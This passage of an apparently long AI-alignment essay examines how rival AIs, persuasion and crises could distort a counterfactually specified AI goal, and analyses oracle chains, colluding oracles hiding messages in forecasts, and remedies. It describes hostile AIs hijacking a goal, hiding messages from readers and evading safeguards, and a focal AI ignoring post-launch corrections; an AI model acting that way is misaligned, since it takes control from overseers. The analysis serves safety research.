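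The 7% in the example comes from these results. Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, and a seventh of 48% is about 7%. This figure is rough because some of those people might have switched anyway, and an average shift one-seventh as large wouldn't necessarily produce one-seventh as many converts. A second conversation would probably win over fewer people than the first, because the easiest to persuade have already moved. But the example allows for only one such conversation a year, and many people now talk to an AI every day.

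It may be possible to change people's moral judgments too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for a stricter or more lenient view. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings in a control condition barely changed.

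The study is small. The chatbot pushed each rating towards the middle of the scale unless the rating was already at the midpoint, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, but their only evidence is that participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

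Other effects fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with an AI made partisans 9.75 points warmer towards the other party than a chat about cats and dogs did. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ), but only about 0.15 remained a week later.

Several rival AIs might cancel one another out, which is the best reply to the claim that they would change what people want. If a second company's assistant argued for the treatment, the vote might stay where it was. That requires the assistants to favor different positions and people to hear from more than one of them. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions they argue for, and a few companies with similar interests could all choose similar positions.

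### An answer given in fear

Suppose the vote is between weapons and medicine. In peacetime, 47% would put weapons first. In the ninth year, a race between two countries to build better AI turns into a war. The government brings the vote forward and gives people a weekend to decide, and weapons win with 51%. Two years later the war is over and support for weapons is back to 47%, but the reading date has passed. The focal AI therefore works on weapons in the actual world, where the war may never have happened.

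A shift of that size is realistic. If opinions on a question follow a bell curve, moving everybody by a tenth of a standard deviation raises support from 47% to 51%. It raises 30% support to only 34%, so the shift matters mainly when the vote is close. Studies of basic values in a crisis often find changes of about this size. Most of them use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition, self-direction and benevolence (care for the people close to you).

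*Changes in Young Europeans’ Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) used surveys of 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries between 2002 and 2014. After the crash, benevolence was 0.245 standard deviations higher. The other changes were 0.1 or less, with tradition rising by 0.08, security rising by 0.06 and self-direction falling by 0.10. Each survey questioned different people, so the results don't show whether any individual's values changed. *Hard times and European youth* (Reeskens and Vandecasteele, 2017) used the same European survey and concluded that values were immune to economic risk. Both results can be right, because Reeskens and Vandecasteele tested whether values followed unemployment, while Sortheix and colleagues found before-and-after differences that remained when they allowed for unemployment. A general mood of insecurity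 could have spread to places where few people lost their jobs.

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, give better evidence of individual change. In *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (2022), Daniel, Bardi and colleagues followed Australians from three years before the pandemic, with 2,321 taking part in April 2020 and 1,442 at the end of that year. Their values had been stable until the pandemic, when order and stability became more important to them. By late 2020 they also gave less weight to caring for other people and for nature. The changes were larger among people who worried more. The same researchers wrote for SPSP, a society of psychologists, that the concern for order had not returned to its earlier level by late 2020, even though Australia had few infections.

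Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, found no average change in values among 187 Italians between July and November 2020. But those whose income had fallen during the pandemic were more likely to have moved towards valuing security and tradition.

The closest evidence on what people might ask of a powerful AI comes from a Dutch panel in Reeskens, Muis and colleagues (2021), *Stability or change of public opinion and values during the coronavirus crisis?*, which surveyed 1,281 people in 2017 and again in May 2020. Religious practice and left-right position hardly changed. Trust in parliament and government rose by about 0.35 standard deviations of individual change, and support for letting experts decide instead of the government rose by about 0.19. Support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament rose by about 0.09, and the priority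 people gave to free speech and a say in government, over order and stable prices, fell by about 0.22. These are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the published test statistics by the square root of the sample size. The researchers took no measurement between 2017 and 2020, so some of the change may have happened before the pandemic.

War seems to have similar effects. *Value changes during war* (2025) compared the values of 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 a few weeks before October 2023 and eight months later. At the later date, they gave more weight to power over others and the security of society, and less to achievement and acting independently. Among those who felt in greater personal danger, the importance of power rose more and concern for the welfare of people in general fell more. *Early adolescents' value development at war time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013) found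 that tradition, power and security became more important to 39 Israeli adolescents during the 2006 war with Lebanon.

A crisis can strengthen people's attachment to democracy, and its effects can fade. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* surveyed 1,479 Ukrainians in three separate groups and found stronger attachment to both country and democracy at the start of the war, but this attachment weakened once the war became chronic. According to *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, earlier research found that the importance Finnish adolescents placed on security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to its previous level. Designers who expect a crisis therefore can't simply subtract its effect, because they don't know which direction the effect will take or how long it will last.

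### Passing opinions and lasting values

All these shifts could be real but matter little if they are only passing opinions and the focal AI is meant to learn lasting values. Reeskens, Muis and colleagues expected that values learned in childhood would be stable and that views on complicated political questions would be volatile, and their data mostly support this. On a scale where 1 means everyone kept the same rank between 2017 and 2020, frequency of prayer scored 0.80 and support for rule by experts 0.35.

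Whether that helps depends on what the focal AI uses as evidence of people's values. A vote on weapons or medicine records an opinion, which the evidence suggests both persuasion and fear can change. A system that inferred people's basic values from decades of behaviour would be less affected by one bad year. It could still go wrong, because people's personal priorities differ from the shared standards they use to justify themselves to others, as van de Poel and co-authors point out. A rival AI might change what people feel able to defend in public long before it changed what they privately care about.

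The stability of adults' values is also less reassuring when the reading date is thirty years away. Anybody under 48 on that date will have been a child at the off-event or not yet born. If people form their values in childhood, many of these people will have formed theirs with rival AI around and will have no earlier values to return to. No experiment or panel has run long enough to show what those values would be. The evidence supports the claim that a rival AI or a crisis would change what people say. A permanent change in what they want is plausible, mostly because of the people who would grow up with the rival AI or the crisis.

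### When influence counts as distortion

People's values always depend partly on the technology around them. In a world without rival AI, schools, television and advertising would still shape what people want. So one can reply that there is no untouched set of values for a rival AI to distort, and that designers who want to know what people would come to want should accept whatever influences those people meet along the way.

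But if no influence ever distorted people's values, the designers would have had little reason to switch off the focal AI. A defender could answer that the focal AI was a special case because it stood to gain from changing the request, while an ordinary rival has no stake in what the request says. That difference is real, but a person who ends up wanting the wrong thing is no better off if the system responsible was built only to sell software. The designers need a way to tell good influence from bad, and they need to apply it to other companies' systems too.

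They could use consent as the test, and count influence as fair if people agreed to it and knew what it was likely to do. A man who asks an AI to argue him out of his prejudices has agreed to be influenced. The participants in Hong Kong had agreed to a study but didn't know that the chatbot was trying to move their ratings. However, people never agreed to most of what shaped them. Children don't consent to their schooling. Nobody consents to being bombed, yet a survivor may have learned something true about war. And people who agree to use an assistant haven't agreed to want different things in ten years, a change that neither they nor the company may foresee.

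Manipulation is a more natural test, since it was the original worry about the focal AI. Influence would count as distortion if it worked by deceiving people or getting around their judgment. But the persuasion experiments show how hard this test would be to apply. In the 2026 study, models made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A listener who has heard 37 claims may therefore be unable to tell whether they have learned a lot or been badly misled. An assistant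 could also mislead people using only true facts, if all of them favoured one side. And the test misses wartime fear, because a war can change what people want without anybody manipulating them.

The remaining option is to count influence as distortion if people would disown the result once they knew how it came about and had time to think. This test covers fear and haste as well as persuasion, because a woman who voted for weapons in a panic may disown that vote in peacetime. It also allows for AI influence that improves people's thinking. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), reflective conversations with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations among 400 participants and had not faded after 14 days. Most people would presumably endorse such a change.

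Reliance on AI might also make people worse at reflecting. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs over four weeks. But their accuracy at judging new items without it later in the same session fell by 7.7 percentage points each week. Accuracy at the start of the sessions fell by only 3.5 points each week, so fatigue may explain part of the drop.

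It also matters who does the reflecting. Bob, the user whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist in the example from Carroll and colleagues, might endorse his new tastes however long he thought about them, though they would have horrified him beforehand. The designers could require both the earlier and the later Bob to approve. That would block his conversion, but it would also block some changes for the better. A slave owner in 1800, for example, would hardly have agreed in advance to be talked into abolition.

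Knowing where a value came from doesn't show whether it is justified, either. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that challenge values by pointing to their origins in evolution. A similar argument against a value that people got from a rival AI would have to show that the AI would have produced the value whether or not there was any good reason to hold it. That argument applies to values from the archive company's assistant, which would have favoured the archive anyway, but it might not apply to values from a tutor that changes its advice when it meets a better argument.

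Reflection is the best of these accounts, because it explains what is wrong with an answer given in fear as well as one that follows a sales campaign. But it is awkward for the design, because the designers built the reference world to find out what people would want after thinking things over, and they would already have to know that to judge whether the reference world had gone wrong.

### Modest and ambitious goals

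Modest goals avoid most of this difficulty because they vary less between hypothetical worlds than ambitious ones do. In almost any hypothetical world, people want to enjoy their lives and stay in control of their AI systems. Their hopes for the universe over the next million years depend far more on details such as whom they talked to and what had just happened to them.

One explanation is that people don't yet have ambitious values in any detail and have to construct them by reflecting, so different paths of reflection lead to different results. Others think such values are already implicit in how people think, and ask why anyone should care about values that will exist only at the end of a long process. A possible answer is that people already care about how they make up their minds, which is itself a modest value.

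A designer could therefore use the reference world only for modest goals. Voters who are calm, frightened or influenced by an archive company would probably all want the disease treated, even if they disagree about what should come first. But if the answer is much the same in every world, designers can get it by asking people today. The reference world is most useful for ambitious goals, which are also the goals that a rival AI or a war could change most.

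### Why the focal AI would go along with it

A capable focal AI would probably notice that something had gone wrong. Its model of the reference world would include the archive company's assistant and the assistant's effect on the vote, and it might well predict that the designers would be dismayed. But it is designed to pursue the answer, even if the designers hoped for a different one. They can't fix this by objecting after launch, either, because the goal doesn't depend on corrections that people make only in the actual world.

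The best reply is that the designers can choose a better learning process. In the formula for the counterfactual goal, the process $\rho$ takes the whole history $h$, so it can use more than the final contents of the envelope. It could discount an answer that people gave under attack. Or it could count votes held at the off-event and on each anniversary, and adopt the request that won most often. In the archive example, the treatment wins the first five votes and loses only the sixth, so the focal AI would still work on the disease.

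The same rule would also hold back a change of mind made for good reasons. If doctors found in the fifth year that the treatment was dangerous, and voters turned against it, the five earlier votes would still outweigh the new one. To treat the two cases differently, $\rho$ would have to distinguish learning from distortion, so this reply works only if someone can first specify that distinction.

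## Rival AIs that write the answer on purpose

The archive company's assistant shifted the vote because its maker sold archive software, and it would have done so even if nobody had designed a focal AI. A more capable rival could have a reason to influence the vote deliberately. In the reference world the launch has failed, but the developer's papers still describe the design, and its staff still know that an envelope is due in ten years. A rival with access to those papers could work out that, had the signal got through, a powerful AI would be pursuing whatever the envelope was going to contain. Whoever writes the request in the reference world controls the focal AI's goal in the actual one. Instead of asking for a sorted archive, a hostile rival could write "build the system described in the attached file and do as it tells you".

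The rival would gain nothing from this in its own world, where the wire failed and nobody is running the focal AI. Writing the request takes some effort and risks discovery, and all the benefit is in a world that, as far as the rival can tell, never happened.

### Paying for an outcome that did not occur

The thought experiment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) has the same structure, in that an agent accepts a loss in one outcome for the sake of another that did not occur. An honest being called Omega, which can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the player for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would hand over $100 after tails.

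Before the toss, a player disposed to pay can expect 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and one disposed to refuse can expect nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. A contract signed before the toss would commit the player to paying, but the player hears about the game only after the coin has landed.

For a rival AI, the failed wire is tails, and writing in the envelope is the $100. The focal AI takes Omega's place, because it works out what the rival would have written and acts on it. The odds are different, though, since the designers may have made the off-event very rare. With a coin that lands tails once in 10,000 tosses, being disposed to pay is worth $9,998.99. The rival bears its cost only if the wire fails and collects its gain in all other cases, so by this reasoning it should accept a cost up to 9,999 times as large as the gain. (A very rare off-event may also make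 it more likely that a hidden AI is already at work in the reference world, which is a separate problem.)

Theories of rational choice differ on whether an agent should pay. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an act causes, and under evidential decision theory, it considers whatever the act is evidence for. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents following either theory refuse to pay, while those following updateless decision theory pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which credits updateless decision theory to Wei Dai, explains the difference. An updateless agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, before taking its own observations into account. An updateless rival would pick the policy that does best over all the ways the launch could have gone, and would stick to it even after the wire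 failed.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), equivalent to counterfactual mugging, helps explain such behaviour. Alice holds a high or a low card and wants Bob to think it is low. When it is low, she can show it to him and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that her card is high whenever she doesn't show it. To keep a high card secret, she has to keep low cards secret too and accept the loss when she holds one.

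In the comments on *Contest*, Dai pointed out that a hostile AI would need this kind of reasoning to exploit a counterfactual oracle. It would have to accept a loss in its own world, where the erasure happened, to take over one where it didn't happen. An AI that considers only what its actions will cause from now on would leave the envelope alone.

### When a forward-looking AI would write it too

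There are at least two exceptions. To find out what people in the reference world would have written, the focal AI has to predict any rival that influences them. If it does this with a detailed simulation, the simulated rival will have the same evidence as a real one. Both know that the wire failed and an envelope is due, so neither can tell whether it is real or simulated.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study what follows from such uncertainty, using Newcomb's problem as their main example. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal reasoner normally takes both, because the choice can't change what is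 inside. But if the player thinks there is an even chance of being the predictor's simulation, the choice might determine whether the box is filled. Taking only the closed box is then better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This argument is stronger because the off-event is rare. Suppose the wire fails once in 10,000 launches, and the focal AI runs one simulation of the reference world whenever the wire works. A rival that observes a failed wire should then be about 99.99% confident that it is in a simulation. If it is, what it writes will cause the focal AI to adopt a goal, so the rival has a motive to write even if it reasons purely causally.

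The argument requires the rival's goals to extend beyond its surroundings, since an AI that cares only about the world it can observe has no use for influence outside the simulation. The designers could also have the focal AI predict rivals in less detail, but that may not be enough, because Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify even with a mere prediction that always matches its behaviour. Their proofs establish a weaker result than the example, namely that under certain conditions the best advance policy is among those a causal reasoner could settle on, though there may be others.

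The other exception is a commitment made beforehand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that, in a related puzzle about blackmail, a causal reasoner choosing which kind of agent to send into the situation prefers the one with the better policy. A rival already running before launch day could therefore set up a program to write in the envelope if the wire failed. The focal AI's prediction starts from the world as it stood at launch, so the program would causally affect that prediction. A forward-looking rival built after the off-event would be too late to affect the prediction. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues observe that if Newcomb's predictor relies on the player's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner has no reason to commit to taking one box later in life.

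Nobody knows how future rivals will reason, and current models offer only hints. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports an informal test in early 2026 in which models from seven developers all took only the closed box. When the prize inside shrank from $1,000,000 to $1,001, the DeepSeek and Kimi models switched to taking both boxes. But taking one box doesn't show that a model would pay Omega, because evidential decision theory recommends taking one box but recommends against paying.

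More direct questions give more reason for concern. When asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, in all 100 answers. Training can change these answers. Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to endorse causal decision theory after training on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. However, a model's answers about a puzzle are weak evidence of how it would act, and they don't show that it has goals it would pursue across possible worlds.

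### A chain of oracles

The worry about deliberate messages first arose with oracles. In the comments on *Contest*, a user called cousin_it proposed that people promise to write to their past selves. After an erasure, they would wait a week and then write down whatever would have been most useful to know, and the oracle would try to predict that message. cousin_it also saw that a hostile AI could take over after the erasure and write the message itself, and that oracles with overlapping forecast periods could relay it from much further in the future. Stuart Armstrong analysed this chain of oracles in 2019.

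Suppose a counterfactual oracle forecasts on 10 June what a share price will be on 12 June, and people will switch on a hostile AI on 11 June if nothing interferes. The oracle is scored only if an erasure stops people from reading its answer. In that case, the hostile AI arrives on 11 June, takes over, and controls the share price by the next day. It makes the price match the forecast exactly, but only if the forecast contains a message, perhaps hidden in the last few digits, that would have led readers to build the hostile AI at once. The oracle therefore gets its best score by including the message. Usually there is no erasure, so people read the forecast and the hostile AI arrives on 10 June.

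An oracle that answers on 9 June and forecasts the price for 11 June would also include the message. If an erasure hides its answer, people will still read the next day's forecast and build the hostile AI on 10 June, leaving the AI a day to reward the 9 June oracle. The same reasoning applies to an oracle that answers on 8 June.

| Oracle answers on | Price forecast for | Hostile AI arrives after an erasure | Hostile AI arrives if people read the answer |
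|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 12 June | 11 June | 10 June |
| 9 June | 11 June | 10 June | 9 June |
| 8 June | 10 June | 9 June | 8 June |

A year of daily oracles could bring the hostile AI forward by a year. Each period can be longer or shorter than two days, as long as it includes the arrival of a hostile AI and leaves it enough time to act. Each message must also work quickly, because an oracle gains nothing from a plan that produces a hostile AI after its own forecast date.

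The oracles in this chain need only causal reasoning, because each receives its reward in the world where it is scored. The hostile AI at every link must be willing to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it rewards an oracle in one world for a message that helps it in another. The chain would never start if all the hostile AIs that might appear were purely forward-looking, but this would be hard to ensure because their builders presumably didn't mean them to be hostile.

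### Oracles that cooperate with one another

Armstrong first wrote that a chain could hasten a hostile AI but not create one, because something has to reward the last oracle. If honest forecasts would never lead to a hostile AI, that oracle would gain nothing by including the message, and neither would any oracle before it.

A commenter on his analysis questioned this with an example of two oracles that run at the same time and whose answers are erased independently. Each oracle could put in its answer a design for an AI that will reward the other. If one answer is erased, people will probably still read the other and build the AI it describes. The oracle whose answer was erased is then rewarded in exactly the case where it is scored, even though no hostile AI was otherwise on the way. An oracle loses nothing by including the design, because it earns zero whenever people read its answer.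 Armstrong agreed, and added a note that oracles which trade in this way can produce a hostile AI directly.

To see what each oracle would choose, suppose an honest forecast scores 80 and a forecast with a hidden message scores 79. An AI built from the other oracle's message would give a score of 100 to an oracle that included a message and nothing to one that stayed honest. Each answer has a 1% chance of being erased.

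| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle includes a message |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 80 | 0.8 |
| Include a message | 79 | 99.79 |

Each oracle does best by matching the other. Two causal reasoners that expect each other to be honest have no reason to change, but two oracles that expect to reason alike would both include the message and get 99.79. Armstrong pointed out that if another laboratory's oracle is certain to include the message, and a careful developer's oracle can read that oracle's code, purely causal reasoning will lead the careful developer's oracle to include it too. So causal reasoning alone is not enough to keep an oracle safe.

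Armstrong proposes solving this by changing how the careful developer's oracle reasons. It first assumes that it will give some harmless default answer and works out how the other oracle would respond. It then chooses its best answer with that response held fixed. An oracle that hoped to trade would gain nothing by including a message, so both would stay honest. The solution assumes that the careful oracle can recognise when another is only pretending to be committed.

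Separate erasures can spoil forecasts even if the oracles make no bargain. Suppose two laboratories train oracles on the company from Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment that would have made 6 without a public forecast. Each oracle learns only when its own forecast is erased, and the other's forecast $f$ is nearly always public at those times. By the experiment's rule, each learns to predict 4.2 + 0.6$f$, and the two forecasts settle at 10.5, whereas a single isolated oracle would have answered 6. This seems a more likely problem than a conspiracy between oracles, because it requires only that both learn well.

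### Ways to break the chain

One of Armstrong's remedies is to erase all the messages together. Each oracle would be scored on a world where nobody reads its answer or any other oracle's answer during its forecast period. The 9 June oracle would then forecast a world in which nobody reads the 10 June answer, which would break both the chain and the bargain between two oracles. The 10 June oracle could still get its reward from the hostile AI due on 11 June, so a risk remains for the oracle one step before that AI.

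This assumes that somebody can identify every oracle, including secret ones and those at other laboratories. The erasures would also need a common trigger. If each of ten oracles had an independent 1% chance of having its answer erased, all ten answers would be erased in the same round only once in 10²⁰ rounds, far too rarely for training.

A cheaper version, also from the comments on *Contest*, needs no common trigger. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that looks $N$ days ahead, the oracle's owner stops using oracles for $N$ days and covers the losses with insurance. This costs little because erasures are rare. It extends Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle the same question, but like that rule, it doesn't bind other owners.

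Shorter forecast periods would help too. An oracle that looks a few minutes ahead can be bribed only by an AI that takes over and delivers the reward within those minutes. Armstrong suggests that oracles with shorter periods could safely give longer answers. This works only if a takeover takes longer than the forecast period and owners are willing to give up questions about next month or next year, which are often the valuable ones.

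Owners could also leave a date that no oracle covers. If every forecast made in May is settled before 1 June, a hostile AI that arrives on 11 June can't reward the May oracles, and the chain can't pass the uncovered date. The May oracles are then safe unless a hostile AI appears independently before June. But a single oracle with a longer period could cover that date, so every owner in the world would have to leave it uncovered. cousin_it objected similarly to a rule against overlapping periods, arguing that people today would be safe only if later people kept to the rule, and that those later people would be tempted to break it to gain power.

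The remaining remedy is to limit how much people read. Suppose an oracle generates 100 messages that people might send back, and hostile AIs wrote 10 of them. Someone who reads one at random has a 10% chance of reading a hostile message. One proposal borrows from differential privacy, a method for answering questions about medical records without exposing individual patients. People would ask a simple question about the whole set, such as whether a line of research is likely to succeed within a month, and add random noise to the result. If the noise keeps the replacement of one message from changing the probability of any answer by more than 1%, replacing 10 changes it by at most about 10%.

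This method works only if hostile AIs are uncommon. If they had written 70 of the 100 messages, they could roughly double the chance of the answer they preferred. The method also rules out long answers such as research papers, and getting those is among the best reasons to build an oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a stricter limit, a low-bandwidth oracle that has to choose from a short list of safe answers. They warned that the limit fails when several oracles work on one problem. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits can jointly select one of 1,024 answers, and outputs that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. A cap on each oracle's output therefore protects people only if somebody also controls how the outputs are combined.

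### From an oracle's answer to an AI's goal

Most of this carries over to a goal derived from a reference world. The off-event corresponds to the erasure, and the time until the reading date corresponds to the forecast period. Suppose a hostile rival takes over in the ninth year of the reference world and writes the request due in the tenth. In the actual world, a good enough focal AI could predict that request soon after launch and start carrying it out. The rival's wishes would then take effect about nine years before the rival could have arrived.

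The rival's task is in some ways easier here than in the oracle chain. A rival in the chain has to bribe an oracle to pass on a message, but the focal AI will predict the request accurately without a bribe, because that is how it learns its own goal. The rival also doesn't have to trick any readers in the actual world, since the focal AI is designed to do what the request asks. It has much longer to appear, too, because the reading date is thirty years away, while the oracle's forecast period is two days.

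A long chain is less likely, however, because developers would probably launch few focal AIs with goals of this kind, whereas companies might put questions to oracles every day. A request could travel further back only if an earlier focal AI's reference world contained a later focal AI that had already adopted the hostile goal and could write the earlier AI's request before its reading date.

Two focal AIs could also make a deal. Suppose two laboratories launch them with independent off-events, and both face the earlier choice between sorting the archive and treating the disease. In each AI's reference world, the other is almost certainly running and could write "sort the archive" in its envelope. If both did this, each would score 10 instead of the 3.7 it could expect from people's own requests. Each AI's way of learning its goal would still be uninfluenceable.

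The analogy with oracles is weaker here. A counterfactual oracle loses nothing by doing the favour in the world where people read its answer, but a focal AI is scored in the worlds where it runs, so any effort it spends on the other AI's envelope comes at the expense of its own task. A forward-looking focal AI would not accept even a small loss of this kind unless one of the exceptions applied. If the two laboratories agreed on a single off-event that stopped both systems, neither AI would be running to write the other's request, but the agreement would not cover a third company's AI.

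A rival that writes the answer on purpose requires more assumptions than the ordinary influence of an assistant that sells archive software. The rival must know about the design, control the answer, and have a reason to care about a world where the wire worked. But a rival that meets those conditions is harder to guard against, because it can adapt to the safeguards. If the designers require evidence that a living person wrote the request, the rival can keep people alive and persuade them to write what it wants. If the designers count the votes held on every anniversary, it can start influencing voters before the first vote.

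Good detection may not deter the rival either. Suppose the rival values control of the focal AI at 10,000 and loses 10,000 by writing the request, while the designers' checks discard 99.9% of such requests. If the wire fails once in 10,000 launches, an updateless rival expects to gain about 10 (0.9999 × 0.001 × 10,000) and lose 1 (0.0001 × 10,000), so it would still write the request.

Limiting the possible answers helps more. If people can choose only between the archive and the disease, a rival can pick the worse of the two but can't attach a file with its own instructions. The designers can also limit who answers. When someone on *Contest* worried that another AI might write the forum posts an oracle was predicting, the reply was to use a private forum inside a safety research team. A rival would have a harder time reaching a small isolated group than a whole electorate, but might still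 reach it. The question-answer interval proposal, which would derive a goal from one person's written answer over a limited period, faces the same danger. Both restrictions limit a rival by limiting what people can express, and a choice between two requests is of little use to designers who wanted to learn what humanity would ask for after decades of thought.

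## Excluding all advanced AI: which world does that describe?

A designer worried about other companies' AI could add a *no-AI clause*, which requires that the reference world contain no advanced AI at all. The off-event removes the focal AI, and the clause removes every rival that might persuade voters, write the request or bargain with another system. Rubi and Johannes discuss the same idea for oracles in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They conclude that counterfactual oracles can keep taking one another's forecasts into account unless designers specify a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. They add that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world.

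The clause could describe more than one world, because designers still have to decide which systems count as advanced and how the world came to be without them.

### Where advanced AI begins

Whether today's chatbots, weather models and chip-design tools count as advanced AI depends on whether the definition uses capability, computing power, date or autonomy. More than a billion people already use AI, so a broad definition would remove part of ordinary life, while a narrow one would leave systems that can change how people vote.

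Capability has more than one dimension, although it seems the natural choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scheme for grading AI systems, separates how well a system performs from how many things it can do, and offers no single threshold. A clause excluding superhuman performance would rule out a weather model that forecasts better than any person but does nothing else. It could still allow a chatbot that is merely competent at a thousand tasks, including persuading voters to sort the archive. Excluding broad competence comes closer to what the designers want, but they would still have to specify how broad and how competent.

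Computing power is easier to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A language model trained on broad text with 10²⁴ operations probably counts, but a weather model or chess program trained with the same amount doesn't. Neither does a model that only transcribes speech, even though it produces text. Computing power alone can't distinguish the language model from the weather model, so the Commission also has to judge what each can do.

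A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It cites a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that continued for ten years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes about 6 × 10²⁸ today. For this reason, the paper also proposes restricting research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests recalibrating the threshold against tests of what models can do. Regulators can keep doing that, but the designers have to fix the clause before launch, for a reading date that may be thirty years away. If they write the recalibration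 into the clause, its boundary again depends on capability.

Banning everything newer than a certain date avoids this problem because it covers new methods as well as new models. If the cutoff is launch day, however, today's chatbots stay, and so does the archive company's assistant. If it is in 2010, the chatbots go, but so do recent weather models and chip-design software, and the reference world has to differ from the actual one for years before the focal AI's planned launch. Designers would also need a rule for when an altered old system becomes a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Under a similar rule, developers could make four successive modifications of 30% each, more than doubling the computation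 behind a model, without ever producing a "new" one.

Autonomy is the weakest candidate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and describes one agent running at five levels of autonomy on the same model. An autonomy boundary would therefore apply to how people use a system. It might exclude a chip-design tool that runs unattended overnight, but it would keep chatbots that only talk, including the models in the persuasion experiments.

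The designers might do better to start from what they fear, and exclude any system that can hold a persuasive conversation or that can plan and act well enough to control the request. That rule would exclude chatbots but not weather models. Chip-design tools are harder to classify. They can't persuade anyone, but better chips help people build AI that can, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes monitoring chip-design software among the ways to enforce a ban on AI research. Yet people also need chips for phones and cars.

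Rubi and Johannes expect any line between advanced AI and other tools to exclude some harmless things and let through some that matter. They note that people can produce self-fulfilling predictions without AI, as when buyers who expect prices to rise create a bubble. A few tools on the wrong side of the line would change the answer very little. Systems just below the line are more worrying, because people in the reference world would have a strong incentive to build the best AI that the clause allows.

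### Two dangers over a hundred years

Even with a perfect boundary, designers can read the clause as conditioning or as intervention. The choice hardly mattered for a small random off-event, but it matters here because the absence of AI would have large causes. Under conditioning, learning that AI never arrived makes whatever could have stopped it more likely, just as learning that the café was shut made a public holiday more likely.

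Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*. Alice, a forecaster, thinks that if nothing else interfered, advanced AI would arrive within the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. She thinks the same about a nuclear war that would cause extinction. The two dates are independent, but whichever event happens first prevents the other. If Alice ignores the war, her median date for AI is 50 years away. If she conditions on AI coming first, the median is earlier, because a late date for AI leaves more time for the war to happen before it.

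To see how much earlier, let $x$ be the fraction of the century that has passed. The chance that AI is due in a short interval $dx$ is $dx$, and the chance that the war hasn't happened by then is $1-x$. The product, $(1-x)\,dx$, adds up to one half over the century, so after rescaling the density is $2(1-x)$. The chance that AI has arrived by $x$, given that it comes first, is

$$\int_0^x 2(1-u)\,du = 1-(1-x)^2.$$

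This reaches one half when $x = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$, so the median is about 29 years. The mean is $\int_0^1 2x(1-x)\,dx = 1/3$, or about 33 years. Garrabrant mistakenly gives 33 years as the median, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The example also works in reverse. If Alice conditions on a century without AI, only the futures in which the war came first remain. The war goes from an even chance to a certainty, and its median date moves from year 50 to year 29.

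### What the AI-free futures have in common

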